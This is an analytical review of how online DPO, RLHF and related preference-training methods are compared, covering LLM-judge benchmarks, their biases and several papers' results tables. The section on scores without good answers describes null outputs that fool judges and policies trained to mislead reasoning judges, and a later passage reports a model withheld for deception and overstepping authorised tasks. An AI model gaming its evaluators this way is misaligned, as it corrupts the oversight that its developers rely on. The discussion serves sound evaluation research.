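With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 42% and 52% when it was asked for more detail or for brevity. Open models that had been through preference training lost the most in the new ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

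Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the researchers sampled 500 high-scoring prompts from 250 topics. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It makes the comparison twice per prompt, once in each order, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. An optional style control extends AlpacaEval's length control with terms for headings, bold text and lists.

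MT-Bench is older and smaller. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model's score is the average of 160 grades, one for each answer. MT-Bench separates strong models poorly. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 23% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87% on Arena-Hard.

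The last three tests in the table need no judge. Researchers use them to look for an "alignment tax", a loss of existing ability during preference training.

### A typical results table

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, tested ONPO, their optimistic Nash method, against three other methods that train in rounds. They started from two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 and a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. In each round of ONPO, the policy generated eight answers to every prompt, and a preference model compared them in a tournament to find a winner and a loser. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

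| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
| | SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| | SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

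ONPO comes first in five of the six comparisons. Its AlpacaEval lead over the next-best method is 7.5 percentage points on Mistral and 4.4 on Llama. Zhang and colleagues give these leads as 21.2% and 9.9%, which are relative gains. The table has one score per method and no error bars, so it can't show whether the smaller gaps would appear again in a second training run.

Some of ONPO's lead over INPO could also come from moving further from the original reference model, since ONPO is not regularized towards it. The table does not report KL divergence, so we can't check this.

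Zhang and colleagues list several larger models for comparison, including Claude 3 Opus. The Llama policy trained with ONPO scores higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval (48.6% to 40.5%) but lower on Arena-Hard (36.4% to 60.4%). The most likely explanation is that preference training improved the small model much more at giving the kind of answer AlpacaEval rewards than at handling difficult prompts.

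Zhang and colleagues also tested the Mistral models' abilities, with mixed results. ONPO averaged 55.4 over six tests, compared with 54.6 for the starting model. The whole gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score on that test rose from 59.7 to 65.5, while the average of the other five fell from 53.5 to 53.4. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 49.5, ONPO 47.8 and iterative DPO 45.7.

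### The missing reinforcement-learning run

In the ONPO abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that their method "outperforms state-of-the-art RLHF algorithms", but the table contains no PPO, RLOO or GRPO run. They say they compare ONPO with other online methods because these have already beaten offline ones, and they describe PPO as unstable and resource-intensive. Those problems are reasons to want an alternative to PPO, but they do not show how PPO would have scored.

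The table therefore supports a ranking among direct preference methods. On Llama, ONPO scores 20 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, but the table does not show how reinforcement learning with the same annotator would have compared with either. RLOO could have tested this with fairly little compute, using the win rate of each of the eight answers against the other seven as its reward.

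The word "RLHF" in an abstract doesn't reliably show what a paper compared. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) report beating "widely adopted RLHF baselines" with a reweighted DPO loss, and they class DPO as an RLHF framework. Under that definition, a paper can report beating RLHF without running any reinforcement learning. He and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it compares DAR with both families.

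A comparison may also lose its clear winner when the test changes. *AERO* (2026) compares a new online method with online DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its main evaluation uses the same reward model that labelled the training pairs, which favours whichever policy fits that model best. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the new method had the highest raw win rate. After style control, online DPO scored 17.7%, plus or minus about 1.2 points, and the benchmark no longer clearly separated the new method, online DPO and the starting model.

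### What the judges get wrong

The order of the answers affects the judge's verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed each pair of answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer three-quarters of the time. The test is hard because the answers are so similar, but so are those of two policies trained from the same starting model. AlpacaEval randomises the order and Arena-Hard judges each pair in both orders, which stops the bias from favouring either model, though it still adds noise.

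Judges also reward padding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 44.5% to 53.5% just by asking it for more detail. With style control, the same request lowered the score from 41.7% to 39.8%.

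AlpacaEval's length control is incomplete. In Dubois and colleagues' own results, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its length-controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama-3-8B model's win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only its target length. Both ranges are wider than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO on Llama. Some of these gains may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can be better, and a correction based on length cannot separate useful detail from filler.

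A fluent wrong answer can also fool a judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 worked through the problem while judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately first and was shown that solution as a reference. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging instructions, picked the correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

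The evidence that LLM judges favor their own answers is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Such a bias should mostly cancel out in a comparison between two policies trained from the same model. It would matter more if one policy had been trained on labels from the judge or a closely related model, because that policy could have learned the judge's particular preferences.

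Even an unbiased judge can be inconsistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran the same GPT-4.1 judge three times on the same answers from two models to 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed for 21% of prompts on average from one run to another. Among prompts the judge had scored as exact ties, 43% changed. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed 38% of the outcomes.

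Yorke concludes that a judge can be reliable enough to rank two models but not to label individual prompts. Online DPO with an LLM annotator relies on these individual labels. Random inconsistency in the labels largely cancels over many pairs, but the policy learns a consistent bias towards length or style.

### Scores without good answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. One scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, matching or beating the best genuine models of the time. Its text confused the judge about what it was comparing. Self-praise alone won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The researchers searched for the successful text deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model can get a top score without answering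 the prompt, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model.

Two years later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a related failure that arose from training alone. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used GRPO to train policies against the smaller judges. Judges that gave a score immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. When the judges reasoned first, the policies earned higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what the user asked.

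The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, a public benchmark. One of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini. The judges' instructions already included safeguards against such outputs. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs, so a policy held closer to its reference model might have relied on the trick less. The experiment did not include online DPO, but training a policy on an LLM annotator's choices similarly rewards outputs that fool the annotator.

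### Newer versions and incompatible scores

To make chat benchmarks more reliable, papers now commonly report length-controlled or style-controlled scores, and Arena-Hard v2.0 has new prompts, stronger baselines and newer judges. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's raised the correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking and the human one from 0.93 to 0.97 and reduced the advantage GPT models had received.

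Because of the updates, several different tests share the name Arena-Hard. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a paper on a DPO variant, explains that it could no longer use the judge behind earlier Arena-Hard v0.1 results, so it re-scored older models with GPT-4.1. Among reinforcement-learning papers, *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) keeps the v0.1 baseline but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, while *SPARD* (2026) uses the creative-writing prompts from v2.0 with GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline. A reader therefore cannot compare online DPO's Arena-Hard score from one paper with GRPO's from another unless both methods were run under the same conditions.

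### The case for LLM judges

One argument for these benchmarks is that LLM judges agree well with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When people who disagreed with GPT-4 read its reasoning, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

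The benchmarks' rankings of whole models also resemble those from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 for Arena-Hard when they control both rankings for style, and a cost of about $20 per model evaluated. A human evaluation of the same size would take far longer and cost far more, so few researchers could run one for every training setting they try.

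These results are strong, but they come from an easier task than comparing two training methods. The correlation for AlpacaEval covers 38 models of very different quality. On Li and colleagues' 20 leading models, it drops to 0.92, or 0.88 against style-controlled votes. GPT-4's agreement with humans also rises with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two policies trained from the same starting model are usually closely matched.

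Optimisation can also weaken the correlation. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature such as length may predict human preferences until developers start to optimise for it. The published correlations come mostly from models that were not trained to score well with the benchmark's judge, so they are a less certain guide to a policy that learned from the preferences of a model similar to that judge.

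### What "alignment" means in these tables

Papers often call these tests alignment benchmarks. The name fits in that the methods are meant to produce answers people prefer, but alignment also covers whether a model is honest, whether it flatters users (sycophancy), and whether an agent stays within the task it was authorised to do. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single score.

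Better judges alone would not fill this gap, because a judge that sees one prompt and two answers lacks the information it needs. To detect sycophancy, an evaluator has to check whether the model changes its answer to suit users with different opinions. To detect deception, an evaluator needs some evidence of what the model knew or did, to compare with what it told the user. Whether an agent exceeded its permissions depends on its actions, which a chat benchmark does not record. A policy could improve on AlpacaEval while becoming more sycophantic, more deceptive and more likely to exceed its permissions.

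The ability checks do not cover them either. TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, comes closest, but a model can do well on it and still lie about its own work. Ability scores also do not track preferences well. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used reward models to rank thousands of language models by helpfulness and honesty. For models with at least 30 billion parameters, the rank correlation between those rankings and an ordinary average of ability benchmarks ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, depending on the reward model and the quality being rated. The honesty rankings are based on reward models' scores for answers, so they do not test for deception.

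Developers do test for the other kinds of behaviour. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because alignment tests reportedly found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Liu and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence of deceptive behaviour after preference training, but it compares kinds of judge and uses GRPO to train every policy, so it doesn't show whether online DPO would have made the problem better or worse.

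## Human ratings of online DPO against RLHF

LLM judges are substitutes for human raters, so a comparison that uses human raters is stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most direct such comparison of online DPO with RLHF in early 2024. The raters strongly preferred online DPO, but much of its lead probably came from better feedback, which reinforcement learning could also have used. Later researchers reused much of the set-up, including He and colleagues in their tests of DAR.

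### The DeepMind experiment

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of a Google language model from 2023, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The policy learned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Gemini Pro judged most of the results. For the main comparisons, three human raters judged each item and scored the answers out of 5.

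The raters first compared online DPO with offline DPO. On TL;DR, they preferred the online policy's summary 63.74% of the time and the offline policy's 7.69% of the time, and the rest were ties. Guo and colleagues don't state the number of posts, but these percentages match 58 wins, 7 losses and 26 ties out of 91. Chance would almost never produce a split of 58 to 7, even in a sample that small.

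The second comparison added two reinforcement-learning methods, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLHF used a reward model trained on existing human labels. RLAIF works the same way, except that an LLM, here PaLM 2-L, labels the reward model's training pairs. For both, Guo and colleagues followed the recipe that Lee, Phatale and colleagues developed at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). The recipe trains every reward model from PaLM 2-XS and uses REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO that keeps the value model but omits PPO's clipping.

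| Method | Who labelled the pairs | How the labels reach the policy | Raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | PaLM 2-L | Directly, on the policy's current answers | 58% |
| Offline DPO | Humans | Directly, on a fixed dataset | 7% |
| RLHF | Humans | Through a reward model trained beforehand | 6% |
| RLAIF | PaLM 2-L | Through a reward model trained beforehand | 3% |

The remaining 26% were ties. If the four methods were equally good and ties were just as common, raters would choose each about 18% of the time, so online DPO's lead is large. But 58% is how often it came first among four methods, not its win rate against RLHF. A policy that was slightly but consistently better than three similar policies would also come first on most prompts. The other three methods are too close to rank, since their shares amount to only about three to six items each if this sample was roughly as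 small as the first.

### Live labels and stale reward models

As the table shows, online DPO and RLHF differed in their feedback as well as in the update. In the comparison with RLAIF, PaLM 2-L is the source of feedback for both methods, but RLAIF passes PaLM 2-L's judgements through a PaLM 2-XS reward model, which it does not update as the policy changes. Guo and colleagues overlook this reward model when they argue that the comparison removes the difference in feedback, so that "only the learning procedures differ".

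To separate the effects of the update and the feedback, Guo and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they trained another online DPO policy with RLAIF's reward model as the annotator. With Gemini Pro as the judge, this policy beat RLAIF, though they don't report by how much. Since the two shared a reward model, the result favours the DPO update over their version of reinforcement learning. But the policy won less than 30% of its comparisons with the online DPO policy that had live labels from PaLM 2-L. Both used the same update, so the feedback alone accounts for that gap.

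Reinforcement learning can also use live feedback. Lee and colleagues tested a version called direct RLAIF, in which an LLM replaces the reward model and grades each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They compared it with ordinary RLAIF on summaries, using feedback from PaLM 2-XS for both. Human raters preferred the direct version 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Neither paper compares online DPO with reinforcement learning when both use live feedback from PaLM 2-L, which would isolate the effect of the update rule.

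Whether the labels came from humans or an LLM seems to have mattered less. When Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF, raters preferred RLAIF's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, and neither rate differs significantly from 50%. Yet on summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human preferences 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the one trained on AI labels.

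PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences on 73% of TL;DR pairs in Guo and colleagues' check. The two papers may have used different test pairs, but there is no evidence here that PaLM 2-L judged old answers better than the reward models did. Its advantage more likely came from judging new answers, which the reward models had not learned to score.

### The size of the annotator

Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller annotators. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each of the other models, as judged by Gemini Pro.

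| Opponent | PaLM 2-XS annotator | PaLM 2-S annotator | PaLM 2-L annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 82.31% | 86.93% | 95.24% |
| Offline DPO | 35.80% | 46.71% | 82.12% |
| RLAIF | 41.30% | 52.45% | 82.38% |
| RLHF | 50.44% | 63.89% | 87.46% |

With an annotator the same size as the policy, online DPO only matched RLHF. Human raters agreed, giving it an average quality score of 3.41, compared with 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for offline DPO. Guo and colleagues count this as a success, because RLHF had human labels and online DPO needed none. That is a fair point about cost. It also means that the 58% result can't be credited to the online DPO procedure alone, since the same procedure with a weaker annotator had no clear advantage over RLHF. (The comparison with RLAIF is unfair to online DPO in this column, because RLAIF's reward model had learned from PaLM 2-L's labels.)

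Lee and colleagues reported measurements that help explain why PaLM 2-XS was a poor annotator. On pairs of summaries where the human preference was clear, it agreed with people 62.7% of the time, against 73.8% for PaLM 2-S and 78.0% for PaLM 2-L. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2-XS chose the same position again 56% of the time, compared with 18% for PaLM 2-L, so it was often responding to the order more than to the text. Averaging the two orders, as Guo and colleagues did, removes most of this bias but leaves a label with little information about which response is better.

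A small annotator did better on helpfulness prompts, where Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS as the annotator to train a larger policy, PaLM 2-S. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the trained policy was preferred to offline DPO 59% of the time, compared with 89% when PaLM 2-L was the annotator.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* also attributes the gains from reinforcement learning with AI feedback almost entirely to using a weaker model to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning than to give the feedback afterwards. Some of online DPO's lead over RLHF may similarly come from knowledge that a small policy gained from a large annotator.

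### Longer answers

Models trained with online DPO also wrote much longer answers than those trained with the other methods, and human raters and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by length and compared average quality within each group. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods in every group.

This makes it unlikely that length explains the whole lead, but the check has weaknesses. A policy writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so two policies' answers in the same length group may answer different prompts. A small sample also leaves few answers in each group.

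Lee and colleagues corrected their human ratings for length by estimating the win rate for answers of equal length, much as AlpacaEval does with its judge's verdicts. RLHF's summaries averaged 161 characters and the supervised fine-tuned model's averaged 132. The correction lowered RLHF's win rate against that model from 73% to 61%, removing about half of its lead above 50%. A similar correction could lower Guo and colleagues' 58%, but it is hard to guess by how much without the raters' individual choices.

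In another experiment, they changed length directly by telling the annotator on the helpfulness task to prefer answers that were helpful and either short or very short.

| Instruction to the annotator | Average answer length | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

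The supervised fine-tuned model scored 3.19, so the shortest answers kept almost none of the gain. Some of the drop comes from worse answers, because 40 tokens is often too few for useful advice, and some may come from raters preferring longer answers. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that online DPO's answer length depends heavily on the annotator's instructions, so researchers could make its answers about as long as RLHF's before asking people to compare them.

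Guo and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of request. They also used PaLM 2-XS as the policy in nearly every experiment. They note that good answers are harder to tell apart than poor ones, so an annotator might give less useful feedback on a stronger policy. This seriously limits what the study can show about today's policies, which are far stronger than PaLM 2-XS.

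### Other human-rated comparisons

Two months after the DeepMind paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) reported a much closer result. Human raters compared PPO with iterative DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PPO won 38% of the comparisons, tied 29% and lost 33%. This is best read as a draw, because with that many ties a five-point lead would need about 1,100 comparisons to be statistically significant.

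The two studies are easier to reconcile if feedback mattered most. Xu and colleagues describe iterative DPO as using a learned reward model, so no large LLM judged its answers live. They also put more work into the reinforcement-learning baseline, and found that PPO did best with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. But the studies used different models and different forms of both methods, so this explanation is a guess.

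Human-rated comparisons that include both families have been scarce since then. Most recent human evaluations address some other question:

- *MaPPO* (2025) has a fairly large one, with 1,000 prompts and five raters for each, but it compares DPO with a variant of DPO. The variant won 59.4% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, using 150 examples and three non-expert raters. The paper describes this as a supplementary check without enough statistical power to serve as a benchmark.
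- At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested successive chat models on users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The training process combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so these tests of whole versions can't credit the gains to one method. Engagement is also a different goal from answer quality.

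### What human raters add, and what they cost

Human ratings can show when an LLM judge exaggerates or understates a difference. With the PaLM 2-XS annotator, Gemini Pro gave online DPO a win rate of only 36% against offline DPO, but the human quality scores were almost equal at 3.41 and 3.46. In *MaPPO*, GPT-4.1 preferred the new variant 52.9% of the time, far less often than the human raters did. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their human raters only about 60% of the time.

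The cost of a decent human evaluation is moderate. An evaluation the size of *MaPPO*'s needs 5,000 judgements. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, assumes that a rater makes 25 judgements an hour, and raters for *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) earned $16 an hour. At those rates, one comparison would take 200 hours and cost $3,200. Comparing every pair among four methods would require six such comparisons and cost about $19,000, and researchers would have to pay again whenever they changed a training setting.

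Using people as annotators during training costs far more than using an LLM. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in the policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which required 256,000 labelled samples. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label for a pair of summaries cost $0.67 and an LLM label $0.06. At those prices, 2,000 steps would cost about $170,000 with human annotators and $15,000 with an LLM. The results therefore mostly show how well online DPO learns from an LLM's preferences, even when people do the final rating.

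With a larger budget, Guo and colleagues would probably have gained more from extra prompts than from a fourth or fifth rater per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) studied this choice using simulations based on real ratings, mostly of toxic or offensive text. They found that evaluations often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, but that adding items helps more when only the majority verdict matters. A win rate depends more on the majority verdict than on the range of opinion.

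Ratings from the same person are also not independent, because a rater's taste for long summaries, for example, affects every item they judge. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) showed that ignoring this makes differences between models look more significant than they are. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. The 91 posts in Guo and colleagues' first comparison would have produced 273 ratings. That is probably enough to trust a split of 58 to 7, but it could not separate scores as close as 3.41 and 3.38.

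## An LLM-judged trial examined closely

Guo et al. and Xu et al. used human raters, but neither study tested RLOO or GRPO. He et al., who presented DAR at ICLR 2026, compared more methods in one experiment. They trained the same model with three online preference methods, three reinforcement-learning methods and DAR, using one LLM as the annotator and another as the judge. They conclude that DAR "consistently outperforms RLHF and online preference learning methods". Their data support this better for reinforcement learning than for online preference learning, and don't show which of the two is better.

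### How DAR works

DAR adds a second KL penalty to the RLHF objective. The usual penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, $\pi_0$. The new one keeps it near $\pi_t$, the version of the policy that wrote the current batch of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big)$$

Here $A$ is an answer's advantage, $\beta$ sets the total strength of the penalties, and $\alpha$ divides it between them. He and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The blend changes with the policy, so the policy can move further from the starting model than it could with a fixed reference.

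This objective has an exact solution of the same form as the standard one: multiply the blend by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescale. DPO rearranges the standard solution into a loss on pairs, whereas DAR trains the policy to imitate its own solution directly. Since the answers come from $\pi_t$, each one needs a weight to correct for the difference between $\pi_t$ and the solution:

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

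The loss is $-w \log \pi(y|x)$, which is supervised fine-tuning with some answers counting more than others.

In the main experiment, the policy writes four answers to each prompt and the annotator scores each one from 1 to 10. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the four, rescaled so that advantages across the batch have a standard deviation of 1. He and colleagues cap the weight at 20. Because the weights are never negative, DAR makes a bad answer less likely only by making others more likely, whereas RLOO and DPO lower a bad answer's probability directly.

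With $\alpha$ set to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.05 in this experiment, the weights are nearly all-or-nothing. If an answer is equally likely under $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$, an advantage of 0.15 is enough to reach the cap of 20, while an advantage of −0.15 gives a weight of 0.05. The penalty for moving away from the starting model changes this only slightly. If training has raised an answer's log-probability by 20, reaching the cap takes an advantage of 0.25. DAR with these settings is close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own above-average answers.

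### The main result

Every method started from Qwen2-7B after supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, which Guo and colleagues had also used. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the annotator. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts per task. He and colleagues ran each method with three seeds and report the best checkpoint saved during training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model.

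| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.17 | 81.34 | 77.91 | 75.47 |
| Online DPO | 78.47 | 88.86 | 83.55 | 83.63 |
| Online IPO | 76.33 | 88.17 | 84.89 | 83.13 |
| Online SLiC | 78.29 | 91.49 | 83.99 | 84.59 |
| PPO | 72.87 | 80.61 | 82.94 | 78.80 |
| RLOO | 77.59 | 87.98 | 85.00 | 83.52 |
| GRPO | 83.03 | 86.93 | 85.50 | 85.15 |
| DAR | 98.27 | 93.16 | 85.84 | 92.42 |

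In the trial by He and colleagues, whether online preference learning beats reinforcement learning depends on which algorithm represents RLHF. Online DPO is 4.8 points ahead of PPO, level with RLOO and 1.5 points behind GRPO.

The order of RLOO and online DPO also changed between versions of the study. In the earlier version, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the reported scores average 84.4% for RLOO and 83.9% for online DPO. In the 2026 version, the averages are 83.5% for RLOO and 83.6% for online DPO.

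All these figures are win rates over a common opponent, which can exaggerate the difference between two trained policies. In the preliminary test of PPO against a variant with both KL penalties, PPO beat the starting model 81% of the time and the variant beat it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that the variant should beat PPO in 69% of direct comparisons, but it won only 60%. He and colleagues report no direct comparison between DAR and any baseline, so it is hard to tell from DAR's 7.3-point lead over GRPO how often a user would prefer DAR's answers.

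### Where DAR's lead comes from

DAR leads GRPO by 15.2 points on TL;DR, 6.2 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. TL;DR therefore contributes 5.1 points of DAR's 7.3-point lead in the three-task mean. Averaged over the other two tasks, the best baseline is SLiC at 87.7%, and DAR leads it by only 1.8 points. Online DPO and GRPO tie at 86.2%.

The 2025 version had another baseline, best-of-four fine-tuning, in which the policy generates four answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. It uses neither KL penalty. It won 98.07% of its comparisons on TL;DR, and DAR won 98.27%. It averaged 90.2% over the three tasks, more than any other baseline in either version, but He and colleagues leave it out of the 2026 version's main table.

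The second KL penalty is a poor explanation for the lead on TL;DR, since a method without it did equally well. Imitating high-scoring answers seems to be enough on this task. The penalties may matter more for helpfulness, where He and colleagues (2025) reported 92.7% for DAR and 88.3% for best-of-four fine-tuning.

Length may also explain part of the TL;DR result. In the 2025 version, summaries averaged 409 characters after best-of-four fine-tuning, 250 with DAR, 207 with online DPO and 162 with RLOO. He et al. regard the 409-character summaries as a sign of over-optimisation, yet GPT-4 Turbo chose them over the starting model's summaries almost exactly as often as it chose DAR's. Without a correction for length, we can't tell how much of DAR's 98% win rate comes from better content.

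On helpfulness, DAR had a higher win rate than online DPO even though its answers were shorter, averaging 362 characters to online DPO's 654. A bias toward longer answers would have favored online DPO, so DAR's lead is more convincing on helpfulness than on summaries, though it is smaller.

On harmlessness, most online methods produced answers averaging 43 to 51 characters, or about nine words, and PPO's averaged 29. Many of these were probably refusals. The judge was asked only which answer was more harmful, so a refusal is hard to beat, and policies that have all learned to refuse will score about the same.

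### How fair the baselines were

All the online methods had the same starting model, annotator and judge, a closer match than in many comparisons. But their training conditions differed in several other ways.

| | Online DPO, IPO and SLiC | PPO, RLOO and GRPO | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label | A choice between two answers | A score from 1 to 10 | A score from 1 to 10 |
| Settings tried | One, copied from Guo and colleagues | Five or six KL coefficients each | A grid of 20 combinations |
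| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Passes over the prompts | 5 | 1 on TL;DR, 2 on the others | 1 on TL;DR, 2 on the others |

The most important difference is that the preference methods learned from less accurate labels. He et al. checked the annotator against existing human preferences on 1,000 pairs per task. When it scored each answer separately, the answer people preferred got the higher score in 75.0% of TL;DR pairs, 73.3% of helpfulness pairs and 73.9% of harmlessness pairs. When it chose between the two answers directly, its choice matched theirs in only 71.4%, 71.2% and 67.2% of pairs, respectively.

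Position bias is one likely reason. In the 2025 version, the annotator agreed with people on 85% of TL;DR pairs when the human-preferred summary came second, but on only 58% when it came first. Guo et al. reduced this problem by having their annotator compare each pair in both orders during training, whereas He et al. describe doing so only for the agreement check.

The researchers could have removed this difference in labels by training online DPO on pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was the winner. Because they didn't, nobody can tell how much of DAR's 8.8-point lead over online DPO came from its better labels. But the labels can't explain DAR's lead over RLOO and GRPO, which learned from the same kind of scores.

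The choice of evaluation prompt may have helped the preference methods. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers using pairwise instructions like those the annotator had used to label these methods' training pairs. The other methods learned from data produced with a grading prompt, which differed from the evaluation instructions.

The second large difference is in tuning. Guo and colleagues used their settings to train a different model, PaLM 2-XS, and there is no particular reason to expect the same $\beta$ to suit Qwen2-7B. GRPO had some tuning, but its KL coefficient, 0.04, was the largest value in the search range, so a larger one might have worked better.

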